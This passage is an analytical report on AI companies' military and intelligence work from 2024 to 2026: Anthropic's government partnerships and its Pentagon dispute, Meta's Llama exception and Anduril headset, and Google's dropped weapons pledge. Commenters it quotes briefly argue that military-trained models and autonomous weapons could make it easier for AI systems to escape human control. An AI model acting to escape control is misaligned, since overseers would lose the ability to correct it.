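Some commenters agreed with Hubinger. One regular critic of Anthropic thought defense work was basically fine, because the main dangers from AI did not come from military technology or intelligence analysis. But the critic worried that close ties to the Pentagon might cloud the company's judgment and make it harder for the government and the public to hold it to account. Another commenter thought Anthropic might gain useful experience running its models in high-security environments.

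Others doubted that the published terms would last. One commenter wrote that "usage policies should not be read as commitments", and expected Anthropic to allow weapons development if it became profitable enough. Anthropic had never promised to keep the policy. It has not announced that it will develop weapons, but its actions in 2025 support the doubt that its terms would last. The employee who confirmed that the June terms applied was describing the rules as of November 2024, and within a year Anthropic was preparing to relax several of them.

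The page of terms that the second employee quoted introduced foreign intelligence analysis with "for example". A skeptic pointed out that one example of an exception does not rule out others, and called the answer a carefully worded non-denial. Anthropic could have settled the matter by promising to publish every exception it made. The skeptic also suspected that very few employees had seen the contracts, and that secrecy rules might keep those few from discussing them with colleagues. If so, an employee could sincerely repeat the company's assurances without being able to check them.

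Even a well-written contract might not help if nobody at Anthropic could see how the agencies used Claude. Commenters noted that US intelligence agencies had spied on Americans despite laws against it, as Edward Snowden's leaks showed in 2013, and that US agencies had run disinformation campaigns on Facebook despite its rules. One commenter proposed having a few Anthropic employees review how agencies used the models. Without a check like that, the commenter saw no good reason to expect the contract to restrain an agency that badly wanted to break it.

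Anthropic has since confirmed much of this objection. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, said in a 2026 court filing that the company could not access the prompts or other data that military users entered into Claude, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). He said Anthropic also could not log in to change or disable a model during an operation, and needed approval from the government and its cloud provider to supply an update. Anthropic had a strong interest in saying this, since the Pentagon was accusing it of being a potential saboteur. But these limits also prevent Anthropic from supervising how the military uses Claude. In its complaint, Anthropic says its usage policy gives it no special ability to "control, oversee, or second-guess" what the government does.

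A senior official told Axios that in early 2026 an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The official was unnamed and on the opposing side of a dispute with Anthropic, but the account is consistent with how Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon had set up the service. Anthropic says it has never objected to a particular military operation.

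A company can train its model to refuse certain requests without access to a classified network, but such refusals enforce a contract imprecisely, because a model given a single document usually cannot identify the operation it belongs to. Anthropic had also trained Claude Gov to refuse less often, to meet its customers' needs.

Several replies addressed Hubinger's position. One accused him of adopting beliefs that conveniently did not put his job at risk, and asked how much time he had spent studying the effects of US intelligence work before deciding it was fine to assist it. The critic then asked whether Hubinger would change his mind about the partnership if the US used Claude to compile a list of union sympathizers from social media and phone data, and gave it to an allied dictator who had such people tortured and killed. The critic later conceded that the opening had been too confrontational,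 but still thought the questions deserved an answer.

Another commenter said that a different Anthropic researcher, who had defended staying at the frontier of AI, stood to make millions of dollars from the company's success, as did most other engineers there. The same commenter thought it slightly counterproductive to criticize the few employees who spoke publicly, since it was good for them to discuss these matters at all. Money makes Hubinger's support weaker evidence that a disinterested expert would reach the same view, though an outsider can still judge his argument on its merits. The hypothetical case is harder to dismiss, because foreign intelligence analysis was exactly what the exceptions allowed, and the agencies would decide what to do with the results.

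One commenter tried to connect military work to the catastrophic risks that Hubinger wanted to concentrate on. The commenter saw only about a 15 percent chance that current alignment techniques could be enough. If they are enough, the commenter argued, it will be because training strongly shapes how powerful models behave, and in that case a model trained for lethal or adversarial purposes seems more likely, all else equal, to cause problems of that kind. Another reply added that some autonomous weapons would make it easier for AI systems to escape human control, or for a small group to seize power.

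This was not a strong objection to the partnership in November 2024, because Anthropic was offering agencies its existing Claude 3 and 3.5 models under terms that barred using them for weapons. The objection became more relevant in 2025, when Anthropic customized models for national security customers and agreed to fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data. Training a model to handle secret documents is very different from training it to kill. But the objection challenges Hubinger's separation of government misuse from catastrophic risk, because how a lab adapts a model for the military could affect how safe the model is.

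Other readers thought the partnership would change the industry more than it changed Claude. One warned that it would erode San Francisco engineers' moral inhibitions about building surveillance tools, and that dictators would eventually get the best of those tools. Another, on a second forum, concluded that AI safety at Anthropic meant preventing unintended harm while accepting harm that a customer intended. That is unfair, because Anthropic's policy still banned weapons and disinformation, but it does identify a real division between much of the AI safety community, which worries about systems escaping human control, and the critics, who worried about what the people in control would do.

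### Evidence of wider staff opinion

These comments came from two people who chose to speak, so they do not show what Anthropic's staff as a whole thought. The company had more than 2,000 employees by March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*. It was smaller in 2024, but two people were still a tiny share of the staff. Hubinger's comment went through the company first, and an employee who opposed the deal would have had more reason to avoid that step or say nothing.

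There is no publicly known survey of Anthropic employees on the partnership, staff letter against it, or resignation over it in 2024 or 2025. No internal argument about it leaked either, whereas one at OpenAI did a month later, after the Anduril announcement. This is some evidence that opposition was limited, since a large revolt would have been hard to hide.

The lack of public objections from staff is weaker evidence than it would be at a company whose employees regularly talk to reporters. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long discussed his thinking openly with employees on Slack and trusted them to keep it confidential. Employees have told people outside the company that colleagues ask him probing questions and that he answers them. Staff who can argue with the chief executive directly have less need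 of a public letter, and any objections about Palantir could have stayed on Slack. Former employees also had reason for caution because some of Anthropic's severance agreements had barred them from disparaging the company. Anthropic moved away from the practice in 2024, after OpenAI drew criticism for similar terms.

Hubinger endorsed only intelligence analysis under the 2024 terms and said that other lines of work would need careful thought. No employee is known to have made a comparable public comment about Claude Gov, the Pentagon contract or the move into cyber operations, so his comment does not show what staff thought of them.

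## Meta opens Llama to defense agencies, 2024–2026

Meta opened its Llama models to the US military three days before Palantir announced its work with Anthropic. At least a few OpenAI and Anthropic employees are on record about their company's defense work, but there is almost no such record at Meta. No staff letter, petition, resignation or leaked internal argument is publicly known, either over Llama or over the military headset that Meta later helped Anduril build. Meta's employees protested about other matters in the same years, so a general reluctance to protest can't fully explain this.

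### The exception to Llama's usage policy

On 4 November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US agencies working on defense and national security, and their contractors, could now use Llama. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 companies that would bring the models to government, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, but it did not name any defense agency. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI, which sells AI software to the Pentagon, was adapting the model for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

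Llama's usage policy had banned military, warfare and espionage uses. Meta made an exception for US defense agencies and their contractors. A spokesperson said the exception also covered their counterparts in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In September 2025 Meta extended the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and European Union institutions. Clegg's successor, Kaplan (2025), said in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that Meta would consult the US government before adding more countries.

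Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers models released in 2025, still prohibits "military, warfare" and espionage uses and contains no exception for defense. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to write in if the policy forbids what they want to do, and promises to consider each request case by case. Anthropic had published which of its restrictions still applied under its exceptions. Meta gave examples of what defense customers might do with Llama but did not list any uses that remained off limits to them. Employees could not tell from the policy page what Lockheed Martin was allowed to do.

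Bloomberg reported that Meta would have no say in how the agencies used Llama. The company's spokesperson said that countries were responsible for using AI ethically and in line with international law. As far as the public terms show, Meta had accepted something close to "any lawful use" about a year before the Pentagon asked Anthropic for it.

Clegg wrote that Meta, as an American company that owed its success partly to American values, wanted to support the security of the country and its allies. He also argued that some open-source model would become the world's standard, and that democracies should want it to be American rather than Chinese. Meta had a commercial interest in the same outcome. A week earlier, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors that he wanted the public sector to adopt Llama "across the US government". Fortune (2024) counted 13 uses of "open source"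 in Clegg's post and pointed out that Llama does not meet the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative.

### The Chinese military researchers

On 1 November, three days before the announcement, Reuters reported that researchers tied to China's military had built a tool on Llama. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. The researchers had further trained a version of Llama 2 on 100,000 records of military dialogue to create ChatBIT, which was meant to process intelligence and inform operational decisions. A separate paper by two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming.

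Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and its makers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called ChatBIT's training data "a drop in the ocean". Meta said any use of Llama by the Chinese military was unauthorized and broke its policy.

The Reuters report more likely affected the timing of Clegg's post, or how much he wrote about China, than the decision to open Llama to defense agencies. Lining up 14 partners takes longer than a weekend, and Oracle and Scale AI had already begun their work. Still, The New York Times, in an article carried by the Deccan Herald, cited two unnamed people who said that Meta's executives already feared harsh regulation of open-source AI and that the Reuters report had heightened the fear.

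### What an open-weight model leaves staff to contest

Employees of a lab that runs its own models can ask it to refuse a customer, prohibit certain uses in the contract, or monitor for misuse and close the account. Most of these requests make little sense for an open-weight model, which users can also retrain to behave differently. Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded model. By August 2024 people had downloaded Llama more than 350 million times, and employees could not have got those copies back by petitioning Meta.

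The remaining constraint is the license, which Meta can enforce only by learning of a breach and suing the user. A lawsuit is little threat to a military academy in Beijing, but it is a real threat to an American contractor, which would be reckless to sell the Pentagon a product built on software whose terms forbade military use. Scale AI, for example, released its military version of Llama after Meta changed its rules. The old ban therefore probably restrained the US military more than the Chinese one. This is the best argument for the exception, but it also means Meta's staff did have a decision to oppose. They could have asked the company to withdraw the exception, list the uses it still ruled out, or keep the parameters of its next models private.

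Scale AI's Defense Llama shows how little Meta controlled after that decision. The Intercept (2024) examined an advertisement in which a user asks which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a concrete building while limiting collateral damage, and the chatbot proposes three, weighing 500 to 2,000 pounds. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that no US targeting unit was using a language model for such decisions and that anyone who suggested it would be laughed out of the room. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb-disposal technician, found factual errors in the answer, including a type of 500-pound bomb that the US does not have. Scale AI replied that the image in the advertisement did not represent what the real product could do. Meta declined to comment.

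A Meta engineer who disliked the advertisement had nobody at Meta to complain to, because another company had built and was selling the tool. Google had similarly defended Maven by saying that the software was open source, but this persuaded few of the protesters in 2018 because Google was also doing the work under a contract it could end.

### The headset with Anduril

Meta's other defense project does depend on its continued cooperation. On 29 May 2025 Meta and Anduril announced that they would "design, build, and field" headsets for soldiers. According to the announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military* (2025), the devices would improve soldiers' perception, help them control autonomous machines on the battlefield, and connect to Anduril's Lattice software. The companies were funding the work privately and hoped it would win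 them an Army program.

Anduril later received $159 million from the Army for a first round of prototypes, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril secures $159 million contract*. In August 2026 an Anduril executive said Army Rangers had just tested a version whose display glasses came from partnerships with Meta and the eyewear brand Oakley, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). Anduril was to deliver 170 prototypes of a revised design, and the Army might choose a producer in fiscal 2028. The sums could become large, since the program's failed predecessor could have been worth up to $22 billion.

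Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, denied that any of this made Meta a defense contractor. "We are supplying them with parts," he said, according to Business Insider's *Meta's tech chief says it's time for Silicon Valley to embrace*, and added that Meta was developing all of the technology for consumers. He may well have described the contracts correctly, but the joint announcement made clear that the parts were going into combat equipment, and Zuckerberg said in it that he was proud to help.

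Employees who objected to the headset could have asked Meta to stop supplying parts for it, as Google's staff asked their company to stop work on Maven. The lack of any known protest over the headset is therefore better evidence of what Meta's staff think than the lack of one over Llama.

### Meta and the Pentagon in 2026

Meta has no publicly known direct agreement to supply its models to the Pentagon in 2026, and it was absent from both the 2025 contracts and the May 2026 agreements. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini, on 31 August 2026. According to Hale (2026) in *We hope to sign the agreement soon*, the White House pressed Meta in June to sign a separate agreement and join OpenAI and Google in a voluntary government review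 of new models.

Although Meta is absent from these deals, contractors can supply Llama to the Pentagon without a new agreement, and the Army was already working with Meta in 2025 on a pilot project to speed up routine equipment repairs. Meta also has an indirect interest in Pentagon spending through its stake in Scale AI. Scale won a $500 million contract in May 2026 to help the Pentagon sift data and make decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026), though that work need not involve Llama.

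Llama is also no longer Meta's main line of models. In October 2026 the company released Muse Wonder, the latest in a newer family (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*). If Meta offers its best models only through its own service, it will again be able to turn customers away, and its employees will be able to argue about which contracts it accepts.

### The missing reaction

Some Meta staff may have objected despite the lack of reports. The New York Times mentioned earlier staff protests against military deals at Microsoft, Google and Amazon in its article on the Llama exception, but none at Meta. However, it published the article within hours of the announcement, too early for a petition. Much of the other coverage was about China, regulation and the quality of Scale AI's product, and the reporters may never have asked Meta's staff for their views.

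On the other hand, disputes inside Meta tend to reach the press. In January 2025, when the company changed its content rules to let users call LGBTQ+ people mentally ill, 404 Media's *It's Total Chaos Internally at Meta Right Now* drew on internal conversations and interviews with five current employees. In June 2026, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) described open revolt in a unit of 6,500 people, where the company had drafted elite engineers to label data. A dispute of that size over military work would very probably have reached the press too, but a few critical posts or a hostile question at a company meeting might not have. It is fair to conclude that Meta had no large protest, but not that its staff approved of the military work.

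Meta's rules on workplace discussion may have discouraged some employees from speaking out, but they did not prevent protest against a company decision. In December 2022 the company told employees not to discuss divisive subjects such as abortion, gun rights and vaccines at work. Someone who wanted to start a thread about war might reasonably have wondered whether moderators would remove it. But in January 2025, more than two years later, staff attacked the content changes on Workplace, Meta's internal network, though that subject was at least as political.

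Fear of losing one's job does not fully explain the silence either. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring of 2026, a tenth of its workforce, and reassigned another 7,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Staff in the Applied AI unit revolted soon afterwards, so the cuts did not silence everyone. The cuts may still have affected what people chose to protest, since being ordered to label data changes an engineer's daily work in a way that a contractor's use of Llama does not.

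The loss of the staff most likely to object may also help explain the later quiet at Meta, but not the quiet right after the Llama announcement in November 2024, because the departures came afterward. Meta reorganized its AI research division and lost many researchers, including Pineau and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who both left in 2025. Neither is known to have given military work as a reason.

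Meta's leaders openly supported defense work. Bosworth, who accepted an Army Reserve commission in June 2025, called the Anduril partnership a "return to grace" for Silicon Valley. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Push Into Defense Tech Reflects Cultural Shift, CTO Says*, he also claimed that a "silent majority" in the industry had long wanted defense projects. He may be right, but silence is weak evidence of support, especially when the executive interpreting it has suggested that a critic leave. In February 2025, Bosworth had told an employee who criticized other changes at Meta to consider working elsewhere (Dorisca, 2025, *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Tells Employees To 'Consider Working Elsewhere'*).

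Meta's history with Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, suggests how much the company had changed. Meta, then called Facebook, bought his virtual-reality startup for $2 billion. It fired him about eight years before the headset deal, after his donation to a pro-Trump group caused an uproar among staff. Mathews (2025) reported in *Palmer Luckey and Mark Zuckerberg ended their bitter feud* that by October 2024 Luckey was saying Zuckerberg had apologized and the eight people who arranged his removal no longer worked there. Luckey is not a neutral source on his own dismissal. Still, staff anger had once counted against him at Meta, and no comparable anger is known to have greeted his return as a partner in building military equipment.

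Of these explanations, the leaders' attitude and the fact that Llama was already public fit the timing best. There is no direct evidence for either, because no Meta employee is known to have explained in public why they kept quiet. The open letter that backed Anthropic's red lines in early 2026 was addressed to employees of Google and OpenAI, so the lack of Meta names on it is not evidence of opinion at Meta.

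## Google removes its weapons pledge, 2025

Google's employees, unlike Meta's, had objected to military work in writing shortly before their company loosened its rules. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the lab's leaders to keep militaries from using its technology. Less than nine months later, Google deleted its promise not to build AI for weapons.

### The DeepMind letter of May 2024

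The letter, dated 16 May, was not public until TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts* described it in August. About 5 percent of DeepMind's staff signed it. The signatories wrote that the letter was not about "the geopolitics of any particular conflict", but linked to a report that Google was supplying cloud computing and AI to Israel's defense ministry under a larger contract called Project Nimbus. They also linked to allegations that the Israeli military used AI for mass surveillance and to select bombing targets in Gaza.

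The signatories wanted DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and set up a body to keep such customers from getting it in future. They argued that any involvement with militaries or weapons makers violated Google's AI Principles, which it had published after the Maven protest. This overstated the principles, which excluded certain applications but not military customers in general.

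Google said that Nimbus was not "directed at" sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The signatories replied that this was not a denial that the technology enabled violence or unacceptable surveillance. One of them told TIME that the statement was "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser".

At a DeepMind town hall in June, staff asked executives to respond to the letter. According to meeting notes that TIME reviewed, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service legally bound its cloud customers. Her answer largely failed to address the signatories' worry that Google's cloud business was selling DeepMind's general-purpose technology to armies, since a promise about what DeepMind designs does not prevent such sales. By August Google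 had met none of the demands, according to four people with knowledge of the matter. One said that leadership had given "no meaningful response".

### What changed on 4 February 2025

Google called its 2018 principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development" when it published them. The version that replaced them on 4 February 2025 has no list of excluded applications. Its three headings are "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together".

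| What Google said in 2018 that it would not pursue | What the 2025 principles contain instead |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | A similar test, under "Bold innovation": Google develops AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people or directly facilitate injury | Nothing |
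| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Nothing on surveillance, only a general commitment to "privacy and security" |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with international law and human rights |

Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance. It replaced the ban on technologies that violate international law with a commitment to procedures, which is weaker because a company can carry out due diligence and still go ahead. Only the weighing of benefits against risks stayed nearly the same.

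Google still had rules for its customers, including an acceptable use policy that forbade using its products for violence that could cause death or serious injury. But the deleted list had limited Google itself, including what its own engineers would build, which customer policies don't do.

Google did not draw attention to the deletion. It announced the new principles in *Responsible AI*, a post that also covered its annual responsible AI report and an update to its safety framework. It added a short note at the top of the 2018 page directing readers to the latest version. Neither the post nor the note mentioned weapons or surveillance.

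### How Hassabis and Manyika justified it

Hassabis wrote the post with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, nearly as pervasive as mobile phones, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks for using it safely. They also wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. Companies and governments with democratic values, they said, should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The following week Hassabis told Axios that many companies now offered AI models, including Chinese and open-source ones, and that "Western democratic values are under threat".

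These are reasons for selling AI to defense agencies, which Google was already doing, but they do much less to explain why it had to delete the list. Google could sell a general-purpose model to an army under the old rules because such a model is not mainly meant to injure people. The list also did not exclude defense against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks, which Hassabis gave as examples of where Google could help.

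The deletion matters for work that the list had excluded, such as software built to select targets for a weapon. Hassabis and Manyika did not argue that a democracy facing invasion needs good weapons and that Google should be free to help build them. Hassabis told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons but noted that some countries were building them.

Google also had commercial reasons. Langley (2025) noted in *Google employees respond after company drops its promise on AI weapons* that Google's red lines had kept it out of military deals that Amazon and Microsoft signed. Hassabis later said that working with governments helped Google work with regulated industries such as banking and health care.

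### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

In April 2025 Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military use to get the chance to build advanced AI. Hassabis said he had not, and that "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental thing had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

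He was right that the weighing test dates from 2018 and that the text still mentions international law. But in 2018 Google applied the test only to projects that the list did not already rule out. Google excluded weapons and abusive surveillance however large the benefits, and his summary omits this exclusion, which Google had removed. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026, makes this criticism in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, arguing that the deletion contradicts Hassabis's claim. He writes that many colleagues expressed disappointment when he pointed this out in an internal channel.

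Hassabis may have been talking about intentions. He had told Axios in February that "our values and our intent has not changed". But a company that doesn't intend to build weapons loses little by keeping a rule against it, and the rule is most useful if the company's intentions or leaders change. Hassabis said he was comfortable because Google had the right committees and "the right people actually in senior positions". By August 2026 he was DeepMind's outgoing chief executive, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026).

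Suppose an army asks Google to build software that picks out enemy soldiers for an armed drone. Under the 2018 list, Google only has to decide what the software is for. It directly facilitates injury, so Google must refuse, even if the army is defending a democracy. Under the weighing test, Google has to estimate how many lives the software would save and how many it would take, how likely the army is to misuse it, and perhaps whether a competitor would supply it anyway. Then it has to decide whether the benefits are "substantially" greater than the harms. Honest people could disagree about every estimate, and Google would earn money only if it approved the project.

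The weighing test can approve a valuable project that a ban would block, and it can reject a harmful one that nobody thought to list. A ban also leaves room for argument about words such as "directly", and a company can delete it. But people notice when a company deletes a ban. In February 2025 anyone could compare Google's old and new principles, whereas employees and the public usually cannot see a committee decide that a contract's benefits outweigh its risks.

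A ban also gives employees a rule to cite. Human Rights Watch (2025) wrote that it was unclear how far Google had followed its old principles, but that workers could at least cite them when they objected to a project. The DeepMind signatories did so in 2024. Under the new principles, an employee who objects has to argue that executives misjudged the evidence, which the employee probably has not seen. Human Rights Watch concluded that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for law.

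Executives' answers to staff changed in the same way. In June 2024 Ibrahim had told staff what Google DeepMind would not build. In January 2026 Hassabis told an all-hands meeting that the lab was "leaning more" into national security work and that he was "very comfortable" with its approach, according to Claw Times, which summarized a Business Insider report based on a recording. Tom Lue, the lab's vice president of global affairs, described to staff how it would decide, saying that it had a "robust process" and that its "north star" was whether the benefits substantially exceeded the risks.

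### The staff reaction

The day after the change, three memes about it were among the most popular posts on Memegen, Google's internal message board. One showed Pichai searching for "how to become weapons contractor?" Another used the line "Are we the baddies?" from a comedy sketch about Nazi soldiers. The third suggested that Google had dropped its pledge to work more closely with defense customers such as the Pentagon.

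Langley reported that only a handful of Google's more than 180,000 employees had shared the memes, and that some of their colleagues might support defense work. He did not say how many votes the memes received. In 2024, Google planned to remove the message board's thumbs-down button after staff feuded there over the war in Gaza, according to The New York Times' *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud*. Without that button, a meme's high ranking would show that many people liked it but not how many disagreed.

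The Alphabet Workers Union, which organizes staff at Google and its parent company, objected on the day of the change. Parul Koul, the union's president and a Google software engineer, said in *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025) that the company had acted "without input from its employees or the broader public". She said staff had long felt that Google should not be "in the business of war", the phrase from the 2018 letter, but gave no figures for how many still did. In December 2025, after Google brought its Gemini models to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, the union's board said in *AWU Statement on Google's Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025) that it was "deeply troubled".

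A week after the change, Google workers campaigning against Project Nimbus called for a "mass response". In No Tech for Apartheid's *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025), they described the deleted bans as concessions executives had made to the Maven protesters. They also connected the deletion to Google's decision, announced at about the same time, to end its diversity programs. They said Google's head of personnel, Fiona Cicconi, had told staff that ending the programs would protect government contracts. If so, Google was willing to change internal policy to protect those contracts, but this does not show that it changed its AI principles for the same reason.

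No mass petition over the deletion is publicly known. The largest response of reported size came in April 2025, when about 300 DeepMind employees in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind staff plan to join union against military AI*, which cited the Financial Times. Five employees had already quit. The employees also objected to Project Nimbus and sales to defense groups, so it is impossible to say how many acted because of the lost pledge alone. Three hundred is still a lot for one site, where a request for union recognition a year later would have covered around 1,000 staff, according to Fortune (2026).

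### Why the deletion did not produce another Maven

Google published the 2018 rules partly to settle the Maven protest, so it is surprising that so few people openly fought to keep them. Short notice can't explain much of the difference between the two reactions, since many of the Maven protesters also learned about that project late.

Some of the people most likely to protest had probably stopped believing in the rules and so had less reason to defend them. The 2024 signatories thought Google was already breaking the rules, and a DeepMind employee told TIME that year that military work "isn't really our decision any more". No Tech for Apartheid called Google's commitment to ethical work "toothless PR".

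They also had little reason to expect that another letter would work. Google had met none of the demands in the DeepMind letter and, by the campaign's count, had fired 50 people after sit-ins over Project Nimbus. The campaigners took the firings as proof that organizing threatened the company, but a cautious colleague could easily have concluded that keeping quiet was safer. Other employees may have agreed with Hassabis about the threats to democracies. Nobody is known to have surveyed the staff, so the lack of signatures could reflect fear, indifference or agreement.

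The best-supported explanation is that the deletion, like OpenAI's change of wording a year earlier, gave staff no project to stop. No engineer is known to have been assigned weapons work as a result. Even for the workers who called for a mass response, the concrete demand was to end Project Nimbus, an existing contract. In May 2026, soon after Google agreed to supply its models for classified Pentagon work, DeepMind staff in London asked the company to recognize their unions, and their demands included restoring the pledge. Google refused to recognize the unions but offered to meet through ACAS, Britain's workplace conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

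## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the support of rival labs' staff, 2026

When Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, its staff had no particular project to stop. In early 2026, the Pentagon gave employees something more specific to oppose by demanding that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and defense contractors. Hundreds of people at its competitors Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic.

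### The ultimatum and the refusal

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The order appeared in a memo under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin wrote it in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, and neither side disputed most of its facts. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had been exchanging emails and draft contract language since early December. The emails were respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Both sides were blunter in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for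 "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, while Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". He said the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company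 as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

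A designation legally excludes a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems, but Hegseth's ban went far beyond that. Under it, an aircraft parts maker could not have used Claude to answer its customers' emails. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Michael wrote a four-page justification afterward, on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal finding on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, which was much narrower than Hegseth's post. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

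### Anthropic's two red lines

By then Anthropic was insisting only on its two red lines, against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. His example was the records of people's movements and web browsing that the government can already buy. Each record reveals little, and an analyst would need a long time to piece together one person's life from them, but a powerful model could do it automatically for a huge number of people. In his emails to Michael, he also warned that Claude might collect more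 information about Americans than its user had intended.

Amodei objected to using current models in fully autonomous weapons because he thought the models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and the guardrails such weapons would need did not exist. He called the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy and said that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

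This second objection could stop applying as models improve, so Anthropic's position would give only temporary support to an employee who thinks that machines should never decide to kill. But the objection to surveillance becomes more pressing, because better models make it easier to combine the data.

Anthropic could not enforce either limit itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit". The military version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the system could not block anything. The company could therefore act on a breach only if someone told it that the Pentagon had broken its promise. The limits still had some value, because officials who wanted to stay within their contracts would have to find another tool for the forbidden work, and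 a lawyer or whistleblower could point to the clause.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. A serious argument underlies the rhetoric. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and voters can remove the president who commands it but not the executives of a software company. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, a lawful operation might depend on the moral views of whichever firm had built the software.

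The Pentagon also worried about timing. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander can't sensibly plan an operation that depends on such a call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) similarly argued that a supplier may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty when the maker of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses.

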